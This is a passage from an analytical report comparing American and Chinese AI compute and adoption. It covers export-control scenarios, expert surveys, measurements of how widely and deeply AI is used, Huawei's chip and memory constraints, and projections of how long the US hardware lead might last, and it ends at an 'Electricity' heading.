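*Recursive Self-Denial*, a more recent Rhodium Group study published on 2 December 2026, estimates how the AI compute installed in the United States would compare with all the compute available to Chinese firms under two policies. Under a "transactional" policy, Trump would let Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud providers. Under a strict policy, the government would crack down on smuggling and remote access and withdraw the licences for H200 sales.

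| Policy | US compute relative to China's, 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The strict policy gives the United States a larger lead in every column, but its benefit in 2030 depends heavily on how fast Chinese factories expand. Strict controls make the American lead more than three times as large as under the transactional policy if the factories expand slowly, but only about 1.7 times as large if they expand quickly.

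The policy may also affect how fast China's chip factories expand. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, argues that tighter controls would speed up China's drive for self-reliance, while continued sales would keep it dependent on American chips. If he is right, strict controls should be paired with fast Chinese growth and a transactional policy with slow Chinese growth. Under those assumptions, the United States has five times China's compute in 2030 under either policy. Its lead in 2027 would still be larger under strict controls, which matters much more to someone who expects a breakthrough that year than to someone who expects adoption to take decades.

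Anthropic doubts that the controls have this effect. It points out that China was already investing enormous sums in its chip industry before the controls began, and its chipmakers have struggled anyway. Rhodium's figures don't show which view is right, because they cover the results of fast and slow Chinese production but not what would cause either.

Rhodium describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum and leaves open whether the fully automated version would give the leader a decisive advantage or have its effects gradually. Its ratios therefore estimate the size of the hardware lead but not its value. They also end in 2030, when a slow transition would have barely begun and China might not yet have run short.

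Rhodium sells research to clients and doesn't sell chips or models, so it has less of an obvious reason than Anthropic or Nvidia to prefer one policy, though some of its clients may have a lot at stake. It thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, while China continues to pursue self-reliance. If the government commits to either policy, people will be able to check Rhodium's 2027 figure within about a year, which is an advantage over most scenarios.

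### What foreign policy experts expect

*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) reports a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey that asked experts how they expected AI to affect the global order by 2035. CFR emailed its own individual and corporate members and those of a network of foreign policy institutes, and received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Of the respondents, 237 answered every section.

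Of the respondents who gave their details, 84% were based in North America and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey provides very little evidence about Chinese expectations. About 41% were 65 or older. On a scale of one to five, 73% rated their knowledge of international relations at four or five, but only 39% rated their knowledge of the technical side of AI that highly. Brandt and Segal say that the sample doesn't represent the wider population.

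Respondents first used a slider to predict how widely the ability to build frontier AI would spread, from 0 (only two or three actors could build such systems) to 100 (dozens could). About 46% expected the ability to remain concentrated and 54% expected it to spread. Only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60, so an average would describe a view that few respondents held.

The share expecting concentration fell with age, from 61% among people aged 35 to 49 to 53% among those aged 50 to 64 and 32% among those 65 and older. Among everyone under 65, about 57% expected concentration. The small overall majority for wide distribution therefore depends on how many older members CFR happened to reach.

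Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, think the split probably reflects two views of the technology. One group expects scaling laws to hold, which would keep frontier AI expensive and limit it to a few developers. The other expects new methods or chips to make frontier models smaller and cheaper. This is a reasonable guess, but CFR didn't ask respondents about scaling. Some of the disagreement may also come from the survey's slider, which didn't show where to place a world with, say, eight frontier developers.

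CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, also asked which of seven possible events would change respondents' estimates. More than 65% said a major open release of a frontier model would spread the ability to build frontier AI more widely, and 53% said a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate it. The seven events didn't include a change in export controls or a Chinese breakthrough in chipmaking, so the survey can't show how much respondents thought a hardware lead mattered.

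CFR also did not ask how quickly firms and governments would adopt AI. Brandt and Segal use the "diffusion" of frontier capabilities to mean that more countries and companies will be able to build the most advanced systems. Ding uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of a technology through ordinary businesses. These two kinds of diffusion can differ widely. For example, two companies make most of the world's large airliners, but airlines in almost every country fly them.

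Brandt and Segal report that 64% of respondents thought poorer countries would benefit meaningfully only if developers moved away from models that need enormous amounts of data, energy and compute. But the closest option on the questionnaire was that AI "becomes a general-purpose technology accessible at low cost". Smaller models could lower the cost, but so could competition between companies with plenty of chips. In that case, poorer countries would benefit from AI while depending on whoever owned the hardware.

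## Measurements of how fast AI is being adopted

AI adoption looks faster when measured by breadth (how many people or firms use AI at all) than by depth (how much of their work they give it). AI is spreading to users at least as fast as smartphones did, but most workplaces were giving it very little of their work when researchers last measured this. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month and a programmer who leaves several agents running all night each count as one user, though the programmer may need thousands of times as much compute. Depth matters more to the value of a hardware lead because heavy use ties up more chips.

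### How many people use AI

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. A month later, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, as PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). Adding the two figures would count many people twice. The figures also cover different periods, and someone who opens an app once a month is a monthly user but usually not a weekly one.

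Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product in a given period. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts with anonymous usage data from Microsoft's own products and adjusts for differences in access to devices and for use on phones. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the world figure at 17.8% for the first quarter of 2026. It rose to 18.8% in the second quarter, according to *微软报告* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

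These counts don't fit together well. Roughly 5.3 billion people are aged 15 to 64, so 18.8% of them is about 1 billion, fewer than OpenAI counts for its products alone. Some of OpenAI's users are outside that age range, some people have more than one account, and OpenAI's figure is a few months newer. Microsoft probably also misses some users.

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* calls AI "the fastest-spreading technology in human history". AI does seem to have spread faster than the internet. OpenAI's weekly users amount to about 15% of the world's population, less than four years after ChatGPT came out. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that the internet reached 16% in 2005, fourteen years after the web opened to the public. AI had an easier start because most of its users already owned a phone or computer.

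By Microsoft's estimate, AI has spread in the United States about as fast as smartphones did, even though trying a free chatbot takes much less commitment than buying a phone. Microsoft put US adoption at 33.0% in the second quarter of 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The Pew Research Center found that 35% of American adults owned a smartphone in 2011, about four years after the first iPhone. But the survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults were already using generative AI in August 2024. If that survey is right, AI has spread about twice as fast as smartphones did. The result therefore depends on whether researchers ask people or estimate use from their devices.

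AI use can also spread quickly when the product improves. In South Korea, the share of people using AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later. Microsoft links the start of this rise to the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. This supports Patel's suspicion that weak products slow adoption, at least for casual use.

Many people in poorer countries can't use AI because they lack internet access, which more AI chips wouldn't fix. In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. About 90% of people in the North have internet access, compared with 66% in the South. Dividing use by access puts adoption among people online at roughly 31% in the North and 23% in the South, so the difference in internet access accounts for about two-fifths of the gap.

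### Comparing the United States and China

Microsoft estimates that China has more AI users than the United States but that a smaller share of its people use AI. Other surveys rank the countries differently. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compared three sources and found that they contradicted one another. The table gives the CSIS figures and adds Microsoft's newer estimate.

| Measure | United States | China |
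|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI, 2024 (SAS and Coleman Parkes) | 65% | 83% |
| Survey respondents using AI, 2025 (McKinsey, for North America and Greater China) | 57% | 56% |
| People aged 15–64 using generative AI, first half of 2025 (Microsoft) | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| People aged 15–64 using generative AI, first quarter of 2026 (Microsoft) | 31.3% | 16.4% |

The sources disagree partly because they measure different things. An organisation counts as a user if one department has tried a chatbot. "Fully implementing" AI in the business is a stricter measure, and SAS and Coleman Parkes found that American companies were slightly ahead on it. CSIS also reports from McKinsey's survey that 25% of people in Greater China regularly used AI for work, compared with 15% in North America, while 31% in Greater China and 42% in North America used it both at work and at home. These figures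 add up exactly to the totals of 56% for Greater China and 57% for North America. The 25% and 15% are therefore probably people who use AI only for work, which would mean that the total share who use it at work is almost the same in both places.

Microsoft's figures for China are the hardest to trust. China's share rose by only 0.1 percentage points in early 2026, the smallest rise of any country in Microsoft's table. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft has limited coverage of parts of China, which makes its estimates more uncertain. Because Microsoft relies on data from its own products, it may well miss people who use Chinese apps on Chinese phones.

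Chinese surveys show much higher use. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), the recruitment platform Zhaopin and several universities found that 97.5% of professionals surveyed used AI at least once a week, up 19.3 percentage points in a year. The share using it every day rose by 16.3 points to 47.8%. Xinhua is a state news agency with an interest in reporting good news about Chinese AI, and professionals who answer a recruitment platform's survey aren't typical of a workforce that includes hundreds of millions of farmers, builders and factory workers. Even so, a 19-point rise among professionals is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's finding of almost no change in the country as a whole, so Microsoft has probably missed some of the growth.

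The number of users matters more for compute than their share of the population. CSIS calculated from Microsoft's 2025 estimates that the United States had 57.9 million working-age users and China had 150.4 million. The same method gives about 69 million and 160 million for the first quarter of 2026. By Grunewald's figures, the United States had five times China's AI computing capacity, and so very roughly 12 times as much compute per domestic user. That ratio overstates the difference in what each user gets, because American data centres also serve a large part of the rest of the world. If Microsoft undercounts Chinese users, though, the true ratio per domestic user is higher.

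None of these surveys measured whether users had enough work for the extra compute.

### What firms report

The best survey of firms outside China comes from researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University. Between November 2025 and January 2026 they put the same questions to nearly 6,000 chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports that 69% of firms used AI but that its effects on employment and productivity had so far been small.

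This survey is far more reliable than most because it used representative samples and identical wording. But it counts a firm the same way whether one accountant or the entire staff uses AI. It could also miss some use by junior employees, since senior managers may not know how much their staff use chatbots on personal accounts. The survey ended in January 2026, before most of the year's improvements in AI agents.

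Shallow use of AI should have only small effects on productivity. Americans used generative AI for 0.5 to 3.5% of their working hours in August 2024. Even a large productivity gain of 30% in those hours would raise total output per hour by only about 0.15 to 1%, which economists would struggle to distinguish from normal fluctuations. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (May 2026) found that the productivity gains investors were counting on had not yet appeared in the wider economy, although American firms had spent an estimated $490 billion on AI in 2025.

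By that calculation, the missing gains are equally consistent with AI being of little help and with AI being very helpful for a few hours a week. Distinguishing between these requires measuring the share of working hours in which people use AI, and the best figure for that is now more than two years old.

Chinese firms report a similar mixture of wide use and modest results. Xinhua cites a KPMG survey from October 2026 in which 81% of Chinese companies had deployed AI agents in their technology departments, compared with 69% of companies worldwide. But technology departments are where one would expect to find agents first. In another survey that Xinhua cites, 59.7% of firms had used "digital employees" to some degree, while only 13.4% had added them to their formal headcount and set targets for them. The second figure is closer to a measure of depth, since a manager who sets targets for an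 agent presumably relies on it for regular work. (Headcount is an odd way to describe software, and some firms may do this for show.)

Almost half of the firms in a smaller survey of 205 executives in China said that AI had returned less than they expected, according to Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026). Many also said they couldn't clearly calculate the return on their AI projects. If firms can't measure their returns, their answers will partly reflect how much they had hoped to gain. Disappointed firms may still be slower to buy more AI, which would keep down demand for chips in the next few years.

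### The study of 1,181 firms

For *AI Development in the United States and China*, published in August 2026, RAND assembled a dataset of companies that develop AI. It did not survey firms about their use of AI, though several outlets presented the report as evidence about how the two countries use it. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reproduces part of the report.

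RAND researchers started with 26,629 firms, the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026). Each firm employed machine-learning engineers, published AI papers, held AI patents or had a model on a leaderboard. The researchers then narrowed the list to the 1,181 firms that actually develop AI. The table shows what these firms work on.

| Share of AI developers | United States | China |
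|---|---|---|
| Sell only software | 61% | 26% |
| Work on manufacturing | 15% | 30% |
| Work on transport | 15% | 26% |
| Work on healthcare | 28% | 17% |
| Work on scientific research | 10% | 5% |
| Work on humanoid robots | 2% | 12% |

These percentages count a small start-up the same as Google, and a company that sells AI to factories may have few customers. The data therefore show where developers expect demand, but are weak evidence of how much AI Chinese factories already use. However, about 16% of the Chinese developers build AI only for their own use, and more than half belong to larger companies in other businesses, such as carmakers and power companies. Some of China's deepest use of AI may therefore be hard for outsiders to see. When a carmaker runs its own inspection system on its production line, nobody buys a subscription or opens a chatbot, so neither user counts nor sales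 figures would include it.

RAND also looked at OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many models. 文化纵横's *美智库* (2026), an adapted translation of the report, says that Chinese models went from processing almost none of the tokens handled by the platform's leading models in late 2024 to processing about as many as American models in April 2026. RAND attributes this mainly to low prices and performance close to the frontier. Token counts measure depth of use better than user counts do, because a long task uses more tokens than a short question. But OpenRouter's customers are developers who like to switch between models, and large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The platform's data also group usage by where a model comes from, not by who uses it. CSIS gives the example of Airbnb, an American company that runs its customer service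 partly on Qwen, a Chinese model made by Alibaba. Such a case counts as a success for both countries.

### What models can do and what people use them for

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives a rough idea of how much work AI could take on. It measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

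The share of working-age people using AI grew far more slowly in the meantime, from 16.3% in the second half of 2025 to 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's estimates. The small effects that executives reported suggest that firms were also handing over far less than two-fifths of their remote work to AI.

Part of this gap arises because the figures come from different dates. Fable 5.2 had been out for less than a month at the start of December 2026, and two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, score only about 21% in Anthropic's own table. The firms that the central banks surveyed in January had much weaker models to choose from. A manager who declined to hand whole projects to an agent that failed 97% of them was making a sensible decision, which should not count as evidence of slow institutions.

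The jump in scores makes it possible to test whether slow uptake is explained by the models' limitations, as Patel argues, or by other causes, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. Until 2026 both views predicted shallow use, so adoption data couldn't decide between them. If Patel is right, depth of use should now rise quickly in work that resembles the freelance projects. If it is still low by the end of 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor will have much better evidence than they had when they wrote.

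A score of 41.3% also doesn't mean that AI can replace 41.3% of freelancers. If about four of every ten finished projects are good enough, the client still has to work out which four. Checking a logo is quick, but checking a financial model might take almost as long as building it. The projects also have a clear brief and a finished product, unlike much office work. Fable 5.2 got its score at high effort, a setting that lets it use more compute on each task, so giving AI whole projects like these would need a lot of chips.

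AI use has deepened most visibly in programming. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts code for much of the software industry. Microsoft reports that pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. Developers uploaded code 78% more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. These figures count activity, and some of the extra code may be poor or unnecessary. They still show that a profession can change its habits within a year when its work is already digital and errors are fairly easy to find.

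American employment of software developers also grew by 8.5% in 2025, to about 2.2 million. Microsoft suggests that cheaper software leads organisations to want more of it, though it says it's too early to be sure. Microsoft sells coding tools and computing capacity, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation. If the same happened in other kinds of work, deeper adoption would keep adding to the demand for AI instead of levelling off once AI had taken over existing tasks. That would favour the country with more chips.

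### A deliberately slow rollout in Utah

At the other extreme, medicine has been slow to adopt AI. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

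Supervision loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

Utah would count as an adopter of AI prescribing from the first day if adoption were measured by breadth. The depth of adoption would be low at first, because the AI does none of the work alone until the 101st patient, and even then it treats one condition with a few creams and gels. The stages depend on the number of patients, so a busy service could get through 500 acne patients in weeks. The limit on speed may then be how long the state takes to approve the next condition.

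More chips would hardly speed up the pilot, because choosing an acne cream takes very little compute and the first stage is limited by the physician's time. Where adoption is slow for reasons like this, a country with a tenth of its rival's hardware could run the same pilot at the same pace. One pilot can't show how common such limits are, though many other medical uses probably have them.

### Use inside AI laboratories

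AI developers use their own products much more deeply than most customers do. When OpenAI staff gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

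These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If researchers mostly delegate tasks they expect an agent to complete, the success rate will be higher than it would be for research as a whole. If they delegate harder tasks as the models improve, the rise from 23% to 46% will understate the progress. OpenAI estimated the success rates itself, and it has an interest in showing that its agents are useful.

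Finishing 46% of tasks does not translate directly into faster research. If a team's work consisted entirely of equally long tasks of this kind and agents finished 46% of them, people would still have to do the other 54%, so the team could do at most 1.85 times as much with the same staff time. Checking the results, dealing with failed attempts, and any work that takes longer than four hours would reduce the gain. The gain could be larger if agents also tried ideas that nobody would otherwise have had time for, provided there were enough chips to run the experiments.

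The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that is $600,000 a year, although the real cost to OpenAI is lower because it doesn't pay its own list prices. A thousand such researchers would use $2.4 million worth a day. If a casual user needs one cent's worth a day, which is only a guess, it would take 240 million casual users to create as much demand. Yet those thousand people would barely affect a survey of how many people use AI. A small company or a single government department could therefore need as much computing capacity as a large country's chatbot users.

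## Measurements of who has the compute and how long the lead may last

In December 2026, Pilz and Khan directly compared American and Chinese compute in a study for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. They projected that at the end of the year the top five American AI developers would average 1.37 million B300-equivalents each and the top five Chinese developers 130,000, a ratio of about 10 to 1. The study uses B300-equivalents because developers use many kinds of chip. A chip that calculates half as fast as Nvidia's B300 counts as half a unit.

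The 80% interval for that ratio runs from 6 to 18. If Chinese developers doubled their compute every year, they would reach the Americans' current level in about two and a half years if the ratio is 6 and just over four years if it is 18.

Individual companies also differ from the average. Grunewald expected one cluster that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses with Oracle in South-East Asia to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents in summer 2026. The five Chinese developers have about 650,000 B300-equivalents in total. If that total includes the whole cluster, the other four average at most 100,000 each.

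### Why the lead has several sizes

Pilz and Khan's ratio changes with what they count.

| What is compared | United States to China |
|---|---|
| Top five developers, by processing speed | 10 to 1 |
| Top five developers, by memory bandwidth | 6.2 to 1 |
| All compute, by where the chips are | 11 to 1 |
| All compute, by who uses it | 8.1 to 1 |

The last two rows differ mainly because Chinese companies rent about a third of their compute abroad, and a count by location includes that compute in the host countries' totals. The figures also imply that Americans use about 10% more compute than the United States contains, presumably because American companies run data centres abroad. The count by user is the better guide to what each country can do today, while the count by location is closer to what China would have left if it lost access to rented chips.

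Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processor. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly, so bandwidth often limits how fast it can work. Processing speed matters more in training and in reading a long prompt. The chips Chinese companies have are less far behind in bandwidth than in processing speed. In Epoch AI's comparison, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast at processing as the Ascend 950DT, the more capable version of Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, but has only twice the bandwidth.

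Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with US export rules, has a similar imbalance, with about 15% of the H200's processing power but plenty of bandwidth. Chinese companies bought roughly 1.5 million of them. In a slow transition, most demand for chips would come from people using models, so 6 to 1 may describe the American lead better than 10 to 1.

The ratio for the top five developers is close to the ratios for whole countries, which suggests that the American lead doesn't come only from a few very rich labs. But national totals also include a lot of compute that frontier labs don't use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* lists the likely users of that compute, including smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and systems for biology, robotics and recommending videos or products.

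### Other counts of China's chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. The estimate uses customs records and includes the chips that China makes itself. It counts compute by location, so it is comparable to Pilz and Khan's ratio of 11 to 1. The two ratios may differ partly because Pilz and Khan project to the end of a year in which American companies were building very quickly. Customs records can also be wrong about where chips end up when smugglers send them through a third country. Epoch AI found trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips had reached China through Malaysia.

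Some estimates cover the chips a country obtains in one year rather than its total stock, and these can show much larger ratios. In an earlier analysis, IFP calculated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip designed for China, the ratio would fall below 4 to 1.

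ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to add up every chip that Chinese companies could use by the spring of 2026. It measured them in H100-equivalents, after an older Nvidia chip. (By processing speed, a B300 is worth very roughly 2.5 H100s.)

| Source of compute | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
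| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

That total is about 1.1 million B300-equivalents, or roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute. Rented chips make up 36% of it, close to Pilz and Khan's figure of a third. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) found that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's compute, which would also make rented chips a bit over a third of the total. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of the four large American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese customers.

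Smuggling is almost as hard to estimate. ChinaTalk ran a simulation 200,000 times, drawing each unknown quantity at random from a plausible range. The median for 2025 was 240,000 H100-equivalents, but it rose to 312,000 because of news that executives of the server maker Supermicro had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

A second estimate, by ChinaTalk, started from the computation needed to train and serve Chinese models, which would take at least 558,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were busy most of the time. ChinaTalk then assumed that only 20% of the country's total capacity is in use at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million, the same as the count of chips. Assuming 40% instead would halve the total to 1.4 million.

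In a speech that a ChinaTalk reader pointed out, a Chinese government official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. If the official meant the 16-bit format that engineers often use for training, this equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for the chips inside China. If the official meant the faster 8-bit format, it equals only about 800,000.

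In an earlier forecast, Grunewald expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents during 2026, excluding rentals, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. Legally imported Nvidia H200s would make up about 60% of the total, Huawei's Ascend chips about 25%, and smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad the rest. For comparison, he noted that one campus being built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, would hold over 300,000.

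H200 purchases, the largest part of that forecast, did not happen as expected. eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* cites a Reuters report that about ten Chinese companies had American approval to buy H200s but had received none, because Chinese officials discouraged the purchases. If no H200s arrived all year, the other sources in Grunewald's forecast would supply only about 128,000 units.

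Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, or around 350,000 B300s. That is more than four times what Grunewald expected from Ascends, and it brings the total back up. His total could therefore turn out nearly right, even though he was wrong about where the chips would come from.

Spending is a check that doesn't depend on counting chips. According to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, China's AI building programme is about 15 to 20% the size of America's, even though it should double in 2026 to $139 billion. America therefore spends only about five to seven times as much as China. Chinese companies probably get less processing power for their money. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar as Huawei's 950DT, though the two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

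### Huawei's shortage of memory

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so its output is a reasonable guide to when China might stop needing foreign ones. The two main parts of an AI chip are the logic die, which does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies and supplies the logic die with data. China finds the memory harder to make in large quantities.

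The favourable view of Chinese chip production depends heavily on memory supply. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argued in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that SMIC had enough capacity to make millions of logic dies. Huawei was also building its own factories, and small improvements in the share of usable dies would raise output further. They calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million Ascend 910C chips in 2026 if memory were no obstacle. But they expected CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, to supply enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for only 250,000 to 300,000.

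Huawei was still using up a stockpile of foreign parts. The United States announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline. Chinese companies had stockpiled a total of 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

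The table compares forecasts of Huawei's output. McGuire made his forecast for the Council on Foreign Relations in *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025). The 17% is calculated from Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's output and the speed of a 910C.

| Forecast for 2026 | Huawei's AI chips | Share of Nvidia's compute output |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, Chinese memory only | 250,000–300,000 | Not given |
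| SemiAnalysis, if memory were no obstacle | Over 5 million | About 17% |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Under 4% |

Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is about five times what SemiAnalysis thought Chinese memory would allow. Leftover and smuggled HBM accounts for about a third of the chips. But half of them, some 750,000, are the 950PR version of the Ascend 950, which probably uses slower, more plentiful memory. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and judged it unsuitable for serving leading language models at scale. Huawei instead designed the 950PR, which has half the bandwidth of the 910C, for reading the user's prompt, a stage that needs less bandwidth. Forecasters who treat a single missing part as a fixed limit can therefore underestimate engineers' ability to work around it.

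The wider conclusion is more secure, because even 5 million chips would have given Huawei only a sixth of Nvidia's output. McGuire found that if Huawei somehow made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much compute as Nvidia. He uses this to argue for keeping export controls, and Epoch AI also credits the controls with slowing Huawei, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on views about policy. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that China is "right behind us", but he has an interest in selling more chips there. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman agree that Chinese chips are catching up on many specifications but point out that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia.

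### Lithography and the next bottleneck

More memory would close only part of Huawei's gap in compute. Epoch AI modelled how far behind Huawei would be if it used only Chinese-made HBM. It split the gap into two factors that are multiplied together, the amount of memory each company has and the amount of compute it attaches to each gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
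| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute produced | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth produced | 71 times | 32 times |

As Chinese memory production grows, Huawei's weak logic dies hold it back more. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns in several passes with older ones, which costs more and spoils more chips. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects this gap to last through 2030, because Chinese EUV machines probably won't be ready before then. That would keep Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's.

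Huawei can partly make up for this by connecting more chips. It planned to ship a system of 8,192 Ascends in late 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 chips. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can communicate with every other at full speed, whereas messages between distant chips in Huawei's system pass through several shared links. Large models that send each token to only a few specialised parts may run well on Huawei's system, but Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show how well. McGuire calculates that even with very high chip production, Huawei could make only about 600 of these systems by 2027.

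Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It hopes that by 2031 two layers of older transistors will match the density of a much newer process. But larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and a stack needs two working dies. If 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, then at the same defect rate only 0.7^(800/137), or about 12%, of 800-square-millimetre AI dies would work. If the dies weren't tested before stacking, only 1–2% of stacks would work, and failures in joining the dies would reduce that further.

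Huawei will practise folding on phone chips first, and its first folded Ascend isn't due until 2030. Nvidia is expected to ship stacked chips with much denser transistors in 2028. But Chinese companies have decades of experience in packaging chips, and export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond layers together. Chinese AI developers who have to use Ascends will also find faults in Huawei's software, which could help Huawei improve faster than its chips' specifications suggest.

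### How long the lead could last

Epoch AI considered an optimistic case for 2030 in which China makes 18 times as much of the raw material for HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce roughly 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia in 2028. Even if Nvidia's production stopped growing in 2028, Nvidia would still make about seven times as much compute as Huawei in 2030.

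Whether a lead of that size in 2030 would last through a slow transition depends on what happens afterwards, and nobody has a reliable forecast of that. Suppose Huawei makes 15 million H100-equivalents in 2030 and then doubles its output every year, while Nvidia's output grows at a constant rate from 100 million in 2028.

| Nvidia's yearly growth after 2028 | Nvidia's output in 2030, relative to Huawei's | When Huawei catches up |
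|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 times | Around 2035 |
| 50% | 15 times | Around 2040 |
| 100% | 27 times | Never |

Recent growth has been even faster than in the last row. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute in chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. That can't continue for decades, because companies would run out of money, electricity and factories. Nvidia's output will probably grow more slowly if customers can't find enough uses for AI, so slow adoption could shorten the lead. Huawei might keep growing anyway, because the Chinese government wants to stop depending on foreign chips, whether or not the domestic ones pay for themselves.

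If hospitals take fifteen years from now to reorganise around AI, the lead in the 20% row ends before they finish, and the lead in the 50% row lasts almost the whole fifteen years. The illustration favours China by assuming that Huawei can keep doubling, but it also understates China's position because it leaves out other Chinese designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba. Google and others also make AI chips outside China.

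### Electricity

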